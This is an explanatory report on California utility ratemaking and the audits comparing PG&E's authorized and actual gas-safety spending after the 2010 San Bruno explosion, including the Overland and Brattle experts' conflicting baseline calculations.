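# How regulators compare authorized and actual safety spending at PG&E and other utilities, and what this implies for AI developers

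## What does it mean for a regulator to authorize safety spending?

Three privately owned companies supply electricity to most of California. Each has a monopoly in its territory, and in exchange it must serve every customer there and accept the prices that the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), sets. The CPUC also oversees the companies' safety. One of the three, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), sells natural gas as well as electricity. Its equipment has caused several fatal disasters, including the 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno.

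A utility's prices have to cover safety work such as inspecting lines, replacing old pipe and cutting back trees that could fall on a wire. Before the CPUC sets prices, it examines the utility's expected spending on this work and settles on a figure, called the authorized amount. Years later, an auditor or consumer group may compare that figure with the actual spending in the utility's accounts and ask what happened to the difference. Checking whether an AI developer has put the money, staff or computing power it promised into safety requires a similar comparison.

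When a regulator authorizes safety spending, it assumes the utility will spend a certain amount on safety and uses that amount to work out the price the utility can charge. The utility has wide freedom to spend the money it collects differently, though newcomers tend to picture the authorized amount as a fund that must be held for one purpose.

### From forecast to rates

The CPUC works out prices in a proceeding called a general rate case. Large utilities file one every four years, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2025) divides it into two phases. The first decides how much money the utility may collect in total, and the second splits that total among types of customer. Only the first bears on safety spending. Its product is the revenue requirement, which NASUCA's *A Practical Guide to Utility Ratemaking* (2025), a guide from the association of state consumer advocates, defines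 as what a utility must collect to cover its costs and have an opportunity to earn a reasonable return. In outline:

revenue requirement = operating expense + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × rate of return)

Operating expense covers costs such as an inspection crew's wages, and customers pay for it in the year to which it belongs. Capital spending buys things that last, such as a pipe or a pole, and its cost goes into the rate base, which is the value of the utility's long-lived equipment that customers have not yet paid off. Each year customers pay part of the original cost (the depreciation) and a return on whatever remains. The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 1233* (2026) explains that profit comes from this return, because shareholders put up part of the money for equipment and earn a percentage on it. An inspection program, however efficient, adds nothing to the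 rate base.

The utility opens the case with a forecast, which it often starts preparing more than a year before filing. The forecast can run to thousands of pages, covering everything from pole replacement to call centers, and it focuses on the first year of the new rates, called the test year. Consumer groups, local governments, large industrial customers and the CPUC's independent office for customers' interests (Cal Advocates, formerly the Division of Ratepayer Advocates) then challenge the forecast. They hire experts, propose lower or different numbers and cross-examine the utility's witnesses. A team of more than 30 CPUC staff analyzes the request, an administrative law judge drafts a decision, and the commissioners vote. The process takes about 18 months if there are no delays.

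PG&E's rate case for 2011 gives an idea of the scale. Twenty parties took an active part, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) *Decision on Pacific Gas and Electric Company Test Year 2011 General Rate* (2011) lists 415 exhibits, testimony from 120 witnesses and 2,911 pages of hearing transcript. At the end of the hearings, PG&E was asking for an increase of $1,064 million a year over the roughly $5.6 billion from its existing rates. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates recommended $181 million. PG&E and 16 other parties then settled on $396 million, and the CPUC, after ruling separately on the cost of old electric meters, authorized an increase of $450 million.

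A settlement of that kind makes it hard to compare authorized with actual spending later. The parties agreed on totals for large parts of the business without individually settling many of their disputes over particular costs. Where they named no figure for an activity, someone has to work one out afterwards, which is called an imputed amount.

Once the commissioners have voted, customers start paying the new rates, and the utility receives the money as general revenue. Flannelly (2026), writing for Cal Advocates, compares the revenue requirement to a budget that the utility must operate within, with shareholders gaining if it spends less and losing if it spends more. In a 2009 decision on Southern California Edison, another of the three large utilities, the CPUC wrote that rates set from a test year do not guarantee that the utility will recover all its costs or that it will spend everything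 in the forecast. Under the arrangement the CPUC described, customers pay the adopted rates, the utility gets a reasonable opportunity to earn a fair return, and the utility does whatever safe and reliable service requires. The passage appears in the Division of Ratepayer Advocates' *DRA Report on the Pipeline Safety Enhancement Plan* (2012).

### What the CPUC approved for PG&E in 2014

The California Public Utilities Commission authorizes money for each major work category and leaves the projects within it to the company, according to the *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) by the commission's Energy Division staff. In PG&E's next case, for example, category BF covered the expense of patrols and inspections on the local electricity network. Within that category, PG&E described infrared inspections, tests of line equipment, patrols after outages,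 and other maintenance as separate activities.

The CPUC could approve an amount for spending category BF without approving a particular number of infrared inspections. If PG&E had spent the whole amount on outage patrols, its recorded spending on BF would still have matched the authorized amount. Regulators who compare spending by category can therefore detect money moved out of a category, but not money moved between activities within it. For some corporate functions, PG&E presents most costs by department instead of by category.

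After the regulator's decision, the utility sets its own budget, a step outsiders do not see. PG&E asked for $1.726 billion for safety-related work on local electricity distribution in 2014, spread over 37 categories and programs. The CPUC approved $1.606 billion, about 93 percent. PG&E's managers then had to choose where to cut the other $120 million, and nothing required them to follow the order of importance in the company's testimony.

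PG&E could not have started its 2014 budget from the authorized figures. It applied in November 2012 for rates that would begin on January 1, 2014, but the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Authorizing Pacific Gas and Electric Company's General Rate Case Revenue Requirement* (2014) is dated August 14, 2014. By then, PG&E had been operating for more than seven months under an internal budget based on its own estimates.

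The authorized amounts for 2015 and 2016 were even less closely tied to planned work. For expense, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted a method that raised the 2014 total by 2.8 percent for 2015 and 2.9 percent for 2016. For capital, it authorized $3.5 billion for 2014 but based the next two years on an average of PG&E's costs over seven earlier years, which produced only $3.0 billion and $3.1 billion. The half-billion-dollar drop in 2015 came from this formula, not from a finding that PG&E's equipment would need less work. CPUC staff recorded PG&E's explanation that it preferred to smooth its work over the three years, spending less than the authorized capital at first and more afterwards. A gap between authorized and actual spending in a single year can therefore reflect how the commission calculated the authorized amount as much as what the company chose to do.

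### How far managers may depart from the forecast

The CPUC's May 2011 decision, D.11-05-018, contains its fullest account of what a utility may do with authorized money. The commission issued it eight months after the San Bruno pipeline explosion, but a separate proceeding covered pipelines of the type that exploded. Several parties had complained that PG&E was postponing projects from its previous rate case and then asking customers to fund them again.

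A utility estimates its costs at least two years before it spends the money. By the time managers set a year's budget, some projects have been dropped and others have become urgent. The California Public Utilities Commission regarded the resulting changes as normal and even necessary for safe operation. In 1983 it had already declined to pressure utilities to spend maintenance money just to avoid a later disallowance (a refusal to let them recover a cost from customers). It noted that the utility in that case had not put off the work to improve its finances. In 1994 it had called it prudent management to shift earmarked funds for a valid reason.

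The commission then limited that freedom. A deferral must be reasonable, especially in its effect on safety, and a manager cannot justify one just by saying that the authorized money has run out. The authorized amount does not limit safety work, because the utility must keep its equipment in safe condition "even if that condition requires more expenditures than the Commission has authorized."

A utility also may not charge customers twice for the same work. In PG&E's previous rate case, the CPUC found that the company was asking for money to remove lead paint and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) even though earlier rates had already funded the removal, and it required the new rates to leave those costs out.

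The decision also raises a concern about the purpose of the rate case, in which the other parties and the CPUC test the needs that a utility puts forward. If managers then pursue different needs, that testing serves no purpose, because nobody has examined the new ones. The commission conceded that even a justified change weakens its basis for having found the request reasonable.

As a remedy, the CPUC required PG&E to file its budget for each year from 2011 to 2013 by major work category. For 2011 and 2012, PG&E also had to report what it had actually spent and explain significant deviations. In its next rate case, it had to justify what it had deferred and what it had done instead, and explain why a postponed project that it now wanted to revive had been safe to postpone. The filings refer to "authorized budgeted amounts," which a footnote to the decision defines as amounts that PG&E's management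 had authorized, so the yearly explanations compared spending with the company's own plan. The CPUC also asked how that plan differed from the settlement behind the rates, but only for 2011.

The rule requires only that managers act reasonably, and the regulator judges their conduct afterwards, usually when the utility next asks for money. By then customers have paid. California law also generally forbids retroactive ratemaking, which means reopening old rates to correct for later events. This makes it hard for the regulator to order a refund of ordinary revenue that a utility collected lawfully but did not spend as forecast. Refusing to fund the same project twice is easier, but it works only if the utility asks again and someone recognizes that the project was already funded.

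Utilities have used settlements to preserve their discretion over spending. PG&E's 2011 settlement said that specific amounts for categories of cost were not meant to limit how management spent funds, so long as the company met its safety and reliability duties. PG&E's summary of its 2017 settlement contains much the same language. The limits of this discretion are still disputed. In September 2026 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2026) asked the CPUC to determine whether PG&E may lawfully collect authorized revenue if it is choosing not to perform material portions of the work that the revenue was meant to fund. The group posed this as a conditional question, and under the reasoning in D.11-05-018 the answer depends on why the work stopped and what PG&E did instead.

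### Who keeps the difference

Flexibility matters more because utilities have an incentive to underspend, and the strength of that incentive depends on how the cost is accounted for. Suppose, ignoring tax, that a hypothetical utility's rates assume $100 million of safety work in a year and it spends $80 million.

Suppose first that the work counts as an expense, such as inspections. Customers have already paid the $100 million through their rates, so the utility keeps the unspent $20 million as extra profit.

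Now suppose the $100 million is for capital, such as new pipe, which customers would pay for over decades. With a return of 8 percent and depreciation of 3 percent, rates bring in $1.6 million plus $0.6 million, or about $2.2 million a year, on the $20 million the utility didn't spend. The utility collects this for pipe it hasn't built until the next rate case resets the rate base to what it has built. If that happens after three years, the utility has gained roughly $6.5 million and given up about $22 million of return that the pipe would have earned over the following thirty years. But it still has the $20 million to invest elsewhere, so its true loss is smaller, and there is no loss if shareholders could earn as much elsewhere at the same risk.

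The two kinds of spending therefore give managers different incentives. California Public Utilities Commission staff said that underspending of either kind can raise PG&E's profit in the short term, but that underspending on capital lowers it in the long term. Much safety work is inspection, maintenance and record-keeping, where the utility keeps the money it doesn't spend.

Regulators can change these incentives with a balancing account, which tracks actual costs against authorized ones and settles the difference later. In a one-way account the utility returns what it did not spend, and its shareholders still bear any excess. A two-way account runs in both directions, so customers also pay for overspending, provided the CPUC accepts it. For the invented utility the outcomes look like this:

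| How rates treat the $100 million | Utility spends $80 million | Utility spends $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expense, no balancing account | Shareholders keep $20 million | Shareholders pay $20 million |
| Expense, one-way account | Customers get $20 million back | Shareholders pay $20 million |
| Expense, two-way account | Customers get $20 million back | Customers pay $20 million, if the regulator agrees |
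| Capital, no balancing account | Shareholders gain about $2.2 million a year until the reset, then lose the later return | Shareholders forgo about $2.2 million a year until the reset, then earn a return if the regulator accepts the extra equipment |

A one-way account comes closest to the earmarked fund that people commonly imagine. It removes the utility's reward for skipping work but does not force the utility to do it. Flannelly cites PG&E's 2003 rate case, in which the CPUC put tree trimming into such an account because the company had consistently underspent on it. The 2011 decision kept a one-way account for tree trimming and created another for a gas program that covered leak surveys, preventive maintenance and training.

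A memorandum account tracks costs for which the CPUC has not authorized any amount, such as repairs after a wildfire. The utility records these costs as they arise and later applies to recover them, but recovery is not guaranteed. The utility must show that the costs were reasonable, and they must be incremental, meaning that existing rates do not already cover them. With a balancing account, by contrast, the CPUC approves the type of work and a level of cost in advance, and it does not automatically conduct a full reasonableness review afterward.

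Utilities record more than a third of their authorized revenue in balancing accounts, according to a state audit cited in *SB 1098* (2026), an analysis by legislative staff in the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy. For the rest, utilities still have an incentive to spend less than authorized, and whether that does harm depends on how they save the money. A utility that inspects every pole for 20 percent less has done what the system is meant to reward, but one that skips a fifth of the poles records the same $20 million saving. Regulators could tell the two apart by counting the work done, and section 740.23 of the California Public Utilities Code now requires utilities to report in each rate case how many units of equipment they installed, repaired or replaced over the past ten years.

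A third possibility is that the forecast was too high. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2666* (2024) cites the state auditor's finding that San Diego Gas & Electric earned more than its authorized return in nine of ten years, which committee staff took as a sign that it may have overstated its costs. PG&E exceeded its authorized return in only one of those years. PG&E's record is consistent with the utilities' defense, which the analysis also reports, that they use savings in one area to cover overruns in another and that the next rate case accounts for what they actually spent. But a poor overall return doesn't show whether a company underspent in a particular category, because it could spend less than authorized on pipelines and use the savings to cover overruns unrelated to safety.

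The reset is supposed to pass genuine savings on to customers, and lawmakers have tried to make it more dependable. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) says the 2024 bill, now law, requires it to review which costs differed from the forecast and adjust the next revenue requirement accordingly. The CPUC did not open a proceeding to write this and other new laws into its rate case rules until September 3, 2026, Utility Dive reported.

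Another recent law may make safety spending harder to check. SB 1098, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, makes the general rate case the preferred way to set utility revenue and allows balancing and memorandum accounts only for costs that cannot reasonably be anticipated in a rate case. Supporters argued that the accounts had let utilities pass tens of billions of dollars in costs on to customers with too little scrutiny. Travis Ritchie, a researcher on utility rates, expects in Legal Planet's *Electricity Affordability Legislative Rundown* (2026) that having fewer accounts will shift risk to the utilities and make them control their operating costs more tightly. The utilities replied that they would have to build larger contingencies into their forecasts.

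Stricter cost control can also discourage safety spending. When inspections move from a balancing account back to an ordinary forecast, the utility again keeps whatever it does not spend. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1098* (2026) requires the CPUC to find in writing, for each account, that the utility cannot control or adequately anticipate the costs. Tree trimming hardly fits that description, because PG&E can predict and control it fairly well. It had a one-way account because the company kept spending too little. The one-way accounts may survive, since the law allows some exceptions, preserves the CPUC's general power over rates, and leaves the treatment of existing accounts unchanged until the commission reviews them.

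## What did auditors find about PG&E's pipeline money after San Bruno?

PG&E was suspected of spending less on tree trimming than its rates assumed. After the San Bruno explosion, auditors working for the CPUC's safety staff concluded that the company had also underspent on its gas pipelines.

On September 9, 2010, PG&E's Line 132, a gas pipeline 30 inches in diameter, ruptured in a residential neighborhood of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people, injuring 58, destroying 38 homes and damaging another 70, according to a brief by the Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013). Line 132 was a transmission line, one of the large high-pressure pipes that feed the small distribution lines under streets. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, traced the rupture to a short piece of pipe with a partly welded seam. The defect was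 visible when PG&E installed the piece in 1956. The board also blamed the company's program for managing the condition of its pipelines, which later failed to find the piece.

### The audit of transmission spending

The CPUC's Consumer Protection and Safety Division hired Overland Consulting, a firm that specializes in utility regulation, to audit PG&E's spending on the safety of its gas transmission pipelines. Overland issued its report, *Focused Audit of Pacific Gas & Electric Gas Transmission Pipeline Safety-Related Expenditures*, on December 30, 2011. Two weeks later the CPUC opened a formal investigation of the explosion, in which the safety staff used the audit to argue that PG&E had put profits ahead of safety.

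For part of the audit, Overland compared PG&E's recorded spending and revenue with the amounts used to set its rates. The rest covered how managers ran the pipelines, including staffing, pipe replacement, inspection methods and the budgets for 2008 through 2010. For that part, the auditors sent PG&E written questions and received budget presentations, job estimates and internal emails.

A series of settlements called the Gas Accords set rates for PG&E's gas transmission and storage business separately from the general rate case. The amounts for maintenance and construction were only implicit in those settlements, so Overland had to impute them. It worked from the papers behind the settlements, and for some years it took an earlier figure and raised it for inflation. The result depends on how the amounts are imputed. Brattle, consulting for PG&E, imputed them differently, and its *Analysis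 of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* reports that the business spent as much as its rates assumed or more.

Overland also had to decide which costs were related to safety. Harpster (2012), the accountant who managed the audit, explains in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* that he excluded customer accounts, sales and administration from the comparison of operations and maintenance expense because none of them pays for pipeline safety. The remaining costs still included more than safety work, since they covered the general cost of operating pipelines and gas storage.

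### What the headline figures measure

Harpster's testimony gives the audit's original results:

| Result | Years | What Overland compared |
|---|---|---|
| $39.2 million below | 1997–2010 | Operations and maintenance expense, with the imputed amount |
| $95.4 million below | 1997–2010 | Capital spending, with the imputed amount |
| $223.7 million above | 1999–2010 | Revenue, with the adopted revenue requirement |
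| $429.8 million above | 1999–2010 | Revenue, with what PG&E needed to cover its actual costs and earn its authorized return |

The two spending shortfalls were small for a business of this size. Based on totals that Overland later revised, they were about 4 percent of the expense and 7 percent of the capital spending that rates had assumed. Both are net figures, so years when PG&E spent more than rates assumed offset years when it spent less.

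It is roughly fair to say that customers paid $39.2 million for safety work that PG&E never did, if one accepts Overland's imputed amounts and its broad definition of safety. The other $95.4 million is capital, and by 2010 customers had paid only part of the cost of the missing equipment, so the combined $134.6 million overstates what they had paid for work that was never done.

The business earned an average return of 14.2 percent on shareholders' money, compared with the about 11 percent that the CPUC had authorized, and the $429.8 million is the extra revenue that produced that difference. Overland counted all of the business's expenses in calculating it, including the administrative and sales costs left out of the maintenance comparison. Any maintenance savings in those twelve years had already raised PG&E's profit, so adding the $39.2 million to the $429.8 million would count most of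 that money twice.

Slightly more than half of the $430 million surplus, $223.7 million, arose because PG&E took in more revenue than the CPUC had assumed. Much of this came from its storage business, mainly from holding gas for other companies for short periods or lending it to them. The remaining $206 million or so arose because PG&E's costs, of every kind, came in lower than assumed. The whole maintenance shortfall would explain only about a fifth of that remainder, so most of the surplus had other sources. Overland criticized PG&E for not spending some of the surplus on gas safety, but it did not find that PG&E had left $430 million of safety money unspent.

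### The budgets for 2008 to 2010

PG&E's internal budget papers give some evidence of why the company spent less than its rates assumed and what work it left undone, which totals of this kind cannot show. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates, which represented customers, based much of its March 2013 brief on the papers that Overland had collected. The Division wanted shareholders to pay for repairing the pipeline system, and it chose quotations that supported that position.

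PG&E had a federal deadline of December 17, 2012 to assess the condition of 975 miles of pipeline in places where a failure would do the most harm. Its engineers preferred in-line inspection, which sends an instrument through the pipe. Federal rules also allowed a cheaper method, external corrosion direct assessment, which PG&E described in its own papers as "a much less thorough evaluation" that relied on statistics instead of direct inspection.

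In a 2007 email, a supervising engineer wrote that in-line inspection of one line would cost more than $3 million and the alternative about $360,000. He said there were few physical obstacles to in-line inspection but there were economic ones, and he recommended the cheaper method, which PG&E used on that line in 2009. Across the system, in-line inspection accounted for 54 percent of the miles PG&E assessed from 2005 to 2008 and 13 percent in 2009 and 2010.

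The Division set out what each department had first asked for, what management approved and what the company spent, here in millions of dollars:

| Year | Integrity management: requested | Approved | Spent | Maintenance: requested | Approved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 67.7 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| 2009 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| 2010 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 71.6 |

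Integrity management is the program that assesses pipelines for threats. The last maintenance figure is high because 2010 expenses included $24 million in costs from the explosion.

These are cuts to requests, and recorded spending on integrity management rose every year, from $11.8 million in 2007. The 2008 budget included $3.8 million of in-line inspection that PG&E had previously counted as capital, which is enough to account for the entire first increase. Departments often ask for more than they expect to get, so a refused request proves little by itself. But PG&E's planners had also written down that the program needed at least $18 million in 2008 to meet the 2012 deadline, and at least $22 million to meet its 2008 mileage targets. Management approved $16.4 million.

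The papers for 2009 are more damaging. In October 2008 the manager of the expense budget asked colleagues to consider letting inspections fall behind schedule, provided they could still catch up by the end of 2012. The maintenance department put off $4.3 million of work that PG&E had categorized as required by code, standard or law. It also postponed training for the operators of gas storage facilities, although a planning document included a warning that this could lead to errors and compromise safety. In 2010 the company assessed 191.5 miles of pipe against a target of 215. It had slowed down because it expected to reclassify some transmission lines and so have fewer miles to assess, but it dropped that plan at midyear.

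Almost none of this shows up in a comparison of authorized and actual spending. In Overland's revised figures, PG&E's operations and maintenance expense for 2009 was $86.9 million, and the imputed amount, which is what its rates assumed, was $87.1 million. But PG&E had to find $6.9 million that year for unplanned maintenance, including repairs to failed pipe, and it paid for some of that by postponing inspections and training.

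The Division sometimes stretched its evidence. It accused PG&E of a "run to failure" policy, a phrase it took from a company document about doing less preventive work on gas compressors in 2010. The document listed more frequent breakdowns as a risk of that saving, but it did not set a policy for pipelines. But CPUC staff had reached a similar view of the inspection program. After an audit in May 2010, they wrote to PG&E that October that it appeared to be devoting too few resources to completing its assessments on time.

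PG&E's financial expert did not analyze the audit chapters on these budgets, and the Division treated the chapters as uncontested, but PG&E's lawyers did dispute what they proved. *Opening Brief of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2013) argues that Overland had not identified any safety issue that PG&E had left unfunded, and that the budget limits of 2008 to 2010 had not affected Line 132. *Reply Brief of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2013) adds that the safety staff never tried to establish how much a safe system would have cost. This was a fair objection to the accounting comparison, which takes the rate settlement as its standard, but it has less force against the 2009 papers, in which PG&E itself had classed some of the postponed work as mandatory.

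According to the Division, PG&E admitted that an in-line inspection would have revealed the defects in Line 132. PG&E maintained, however, that no operator unaware of the faulty piece would reasonably have done anything that exposed it. Both statements can be true, since PG&E had assessed the line by a cheaper method, which the rules permitted.

The Division also pointed to an earlier cut. In 2000 PG&E ended a program that committed it to replacing 15 miles of pipe a year, and over the next eleven years it replaced about 25 miles instead of 165. The Division wrote that it was "possible" PG&E would have replaced Line 132 before 2010 under the old program. PG&E answered that the program would not have replaced the whole line or the section that failed. The budget papers are good evidence that managers cut safety work to save money, but much weaker evidence that those cuts caused the explosion.

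### The audit of local distribution lines

Overland did a similar audit of PG&E's distribution lines and delivered it to the CPUC at the end of May 2013. These lines are usually no more than a couple of inches across, but a leak from one in Rancho Cordova caused a 2008 explosion that killed a homeowner. Some coverage blurred the difference between the two systems. Claims Journal (2013) described the money as meant for the gas network in the decade before the San Bruno blast, while KPBS (2013) noted that the pipe that exploded there was not the kind covered by this audit.

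Overland found that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E left unspent more than $50 million it had received to fix and maintain distribution pipes. *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* (Van Derbeken, San Francisco Chronicle) also reports that from 2003 to 2010 the company collected $202 million more from its distribution customers than it was entitled to earn. As in the transmission audit, the larger figure includes unspent safety money from those years, along with savings on bill collection and administration, so adding the two figures would double-count some of the money.

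Overland blamed ineffective management and said that the executives in charge had "placed excessive emphasis on cost containment." PG&E's total spending fell short of the authorized amount even though it had spent more than $100 million on emergency repairs in the years just before and after the San Bruno explosion. The auditors also drew on a 2011 internal audit, which had found that for 10 percent of reported leaks PG&E did not track the tests that should follow a repair, and that for 5 percent it had no record of any repair. PG&E disputed some of Overland's findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than it received from customers.

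That reply leaves the earlier years unexplained, and Overland said it could not account for exactly how PG&E had used the unspent money.

### Did the money pay for bonuses?

A more serious accusation had been circulating since the transmission audit became public. An online forum post linking to newspaper coverage of the audit was titled *PG&E diverted safety money for profits, bonuses* (2012). Van Derbeken and KPBS later wrote that PG&E had "diverted" tens of millions of dollars from transmission pipe maintenance, but neither said the money went to bonuses.

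Overland was more cautious, writing that PG&E "chose to use the surplus revenues for general corporate purposes." The Division of Ratepayer Advocates quoted the passage in January 2012, when it was opposing PG&E's request that customers pay $222.8 million to put its pipeline records in order. General corporate purposes could include bonuses, but also dividends, debt payments or new electrical equipment. The surplus revenues were the $430 million of extra profit, most of which had nothing to do with maintenance. The forum title conflates that surplus with the much smaller shortfall in spending, and names a use that Overland did not.

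An audit of PG&E's bank accounts could not have shown where any unspent pipeline safety money went, because a utility's ordinary revenue goes into a common pool. Suppose a utility collects $100 million, of which its rates assume $10 million for inspections, but spends only $6 million on them. In the same year, it pays $4 million in bonuses and spends $4 million more than planned on storm repairs. Because the dollars are interchangeable, the accounts can't show whether the unspent inspection money paid for the bonuses or the repairs. An auditor can instead ask what the company would have given up if it had done all the inspections. Answering that requires evidence of how managers made the decision, such as a memo that weighs one use against the other or a bonus plan that rewards them for coming in under budget.

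For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the money became profit. The transmission and storage business earned more than its authorized return, as experts on both sides agreed. But PG&E argued that the company as a whole had earned about what the CPUC authorized, and that nobody had shown the surplus going to anything except utility operations. If so, the surplus may have covered overruns elsewhere in the company, and shareholders would not have kept it.

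Bonuses did affect gas safety at PG&E in another way. The Chronicle reported that until 2007, managers received bonuses if their crews found fewer leaks in the distribution system. After the company ended the scheme, it had to reinspect the whole system, and crews reported nearly ten times as many high-priority leaks each year.

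## Why did two experts reach opposite results from the same accounts?

Overland compared PG&E's spending on its gas transmission pipelines with the authorized amounts and found that PG&E had underspent. For most years, however, nobody had recorded the authorized amounts when the rates took effect. PG&E hired another expert, Matthew P. O'Loughlin of the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, to work them out independently. O'Loughlin is a principal there and frequently testifies on pipeline rates, according to Brattle's *Matthew P. O'Loughlin* (2025). In June 2012 he told the CPUC that PG&E had spent more than its rates assumed. Gary Harpster replied for Overland in August and corrected some of his own figures in September.

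The two experts hardly disagreed about what PG&E had spent. For capital, they used the same recorded amount in every year from 1997 to 2010, and the totals in Harpster's testimony, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | Overland (revised) | O'Loughlin |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1,616 | 1,616 |
| Imputed | 1,733 | 1,355 |
| Result | 117 below | 262 above |

The two imputed totals differ by $378 million, and so do the two results. The dispute over capital was therefore entirely about the baseline, and checking more invoices or ledgers could not have settled it.

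The yearly figures can be grouped by the rate agreements that applied at the time, again in millions of dollars:

| Years | Actual | Imputed by Overland | Imputed by O'Loughlin | Overland's result | O'Loughlin's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 429 | 451 | 485 | 22 below | 56 below |
| 2003 | 89 | 100 | 56 | 11 below | 33 above |
| 2004 | 81 | 142 | 142 | 61 below | 61 below |
| 2005–2007 | 407 | 378 | 336 | 29 above | 71 above |
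| 2008–2010 | 610 | 662 | 335 | 52 below | 275 above |

The two experts nearly agreed about the eight years through 2004. Overland calculated that PG&E spent $94 million less than its rates assumed, and O'Loughlin calculated that it spent $84 million less. Brattle's conclusion that PG&E spent at least as much as its rates assumed is true of O'Loughlin's total only because he found such a large excess after 2004.

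### Why nobody could look up the authorized amounts

The first Gas Accord, dated August 1996, covered 1997 through 2002. It listed a price for each service in each year but gave no overall revenue requirement or capital budget. The parties had started from PG&E's 1996 costs, held most prices flat for 1997 and raised them by 2.5 percent a year after that. A second accord kept 2003 prices at their 2002 level.

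The CPUC decided a rate case for 2004, and the calculations behind its decision listed the costs it had allowed. Using those calculations, the two experts arrived at capital figures within $50,000 of each other. The third accord, which covered 2005 through 2007, included a detailed capital figure for 2005 only. PG&E signed the fourth, covering 2008 through 2010, in March 2007 without a prior rate application.

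For most years, then, each expert had to start from the prices and estimate how much investment they were meant to support.

### Two ways to work backward from a price

For 1997 through 2002, Overland used the ordinary rate formula in reverse, working from revenue back to capital spending. In the earlier example, $20 million of new pipe added about $2.2 million a year to what customers paid. So if a settlement provided $2.2 million a year more than a utility needed for its existing equipment and operations, one can infer that it allowed for about $20 million of new pipe.

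Overland took each year's revenue requirement from the working papers behind the settlement, leaving out Line 401, a large and fairly new pipeline which those papers covered separately. It subtracted operating costs, taxes and depreciation. It kept depreciation at the 1996 rate of 3.01 percent of the equipment's original cost. It then solved for the yearly investment at which the remaining revenue would give shareholders exactly their authorized return. After revisions, Overland arrived at $75.2 million for each of the six years.

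O'Loughlin accepted the idea of solving for investment in this way but objected to Overland's inputs. His own method used a simple accounting identity:

capital spending = increase in net plant + depreciation

Net plant is the original cost of the equipment minus the depreciation to date, so the equipment a company adds in a year equals the growth in net plant plus that year's depreciation. O'Loughlin took the net plant and depreciation behind the 1996 rates and raised both by the same percentage as the prices. For 1998 this gave growth in net plant of $31.8 million and depreciation of $55.2 million, or $87 million of added equipment. He then added $14 million for pollution controls that the settlement listed separately, for a total of about $101 million.

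He also used a spreadsheet routine to smooth the yearly values. Harpster called it a black box, but showed that it mostly moved money between years and hardly changed the totals.

The main weakness of O'Loughlin's method is its assumption that net plant grows at the same rate as prices. Net plant consists mostly of pipe that PG&E bought long ago, and inflation does not raise what the company paid for it. While prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, the assumption produced a higher baseline than Overland's, which made PG&E look worse. But when prices grew more slowly or not at all, it allowed for less investment. In 2003 and from 2007 onward, when Overland used forecasts instead, O'Loughlin's baseline was far below Overland's.

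### The gap in 2008 to 2010

Under the fourth accord, the revenue that O'Loughlin used to set his growth rates rose by 0.6 percent in 2008 and by about 0.1 percent in each of the next two years. His method therefore produced almost no growth in net plant. In effect, it assumed that rates paid for little more than replacing what PG&E wrote off each year. For 2008, it added a $4.3 million increase in net plant to $85.4 million in depreciation, for imputed capital spending of $89.7 million. PG&E actually spent $216.8 million that year.

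For 2008 and 2009, Overland used figures of $222 million and $250 million from a PG&E forecast instead of solving for them. PG&E had prepared this detailed forecast, known as the litigation forecast, for the settlement talks. It gave the forecast to the other parties, and later to the CPUC to support its request for approval of the accord.

In its opening brief, PG&E argued that Harpster had ignored the terms of the settlements and significantly overstated the amounts for 2008 through 2010. The forecast was what PG&E would have requested in a rate case, not what the CPUC had authorized, and the settlement gave PG&E about $75 million less revenue over the three years. O'Loughlin made the same point more broadly, calculating that Overland's baselines implied revenue $382 million above what the CPUC had approved for 1999 through 2010. About $93 million of that was for 2008 through 2010, and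 the rest was for earlier years.

The reply in Harpster's testimony relies on PG&E's own expectations. Nine days before it submitted the accord, PG&E projected that the new prices would bring in $1,499 million over three years, more than the $1,451 million required to carry out the whole litigation forecast. PG&E confirmed in writing that the settlement it had negotiated gave it a reasonable opportunity to earn the forecast amount, and it later collected $1,517 million. The company also never told the CPUC that accepting the lower settlement figures would mean cutting its construction plans.

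PG&E was right that the CPUC had not authorized the litigation forecast line by line. But Harpster had good evidence that the forecast was PG&E's actual plan and that the company expected its prices to pay for it. If PG&E had accepted O'Loughlin's baseline, it would have given up $253 million of planned investment, an average of $84 million a year, yet the record shows no such concession. In the next settlement, the parties negotiated and listed cuts that averaged $39 million a year.

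Another of Harpster's arguments is weaker. He asked PG&E for documents explaining why it had spent 82 percent more than O'Loughlin's baseline, and PG&E knew of none. Harpster found it implausible that such a large overrun had no documented explanation. PG&E answered that it set its budgets based on operational needs, independently of any imputed amount. The experts calculated these amounts only afterward, so managers could hardly have written memos about exceeding them.

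### Projects that customers paid for only on completion

Both baselines for 2008 through 2010 contained errors involving five local pipeline projects. The fourth accord allowed PG&E to add a surcharge for each project, starting the January after that project was finished.

O'Loughlin did not count a project until its surcharge began. He therefore put $71.6 million into 2009 for projects PG&E had finished in 2008, although the company had planned to spend that money between 2005 and 2008. He counted nothing for Line 406, which PG&E finished in October 2010, because its surcharge began on January 1, 2011. Harpster pointed out that if that surcharge had started a day earlier, customers would have paid about $14,000 more and O'Loughlin's baseline would have risen by $43.1 million.

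O'Loughlin left Line 406 out of the baseline but kept the $49.7 million that PG&E spent on it in the actual figures. His method therefore counted the project's full cost as overspending, even though the settlement had expressly provided for it. Leaving Line 406 out would be reasonable if the only question were what customers had paid for by the end of 2010.

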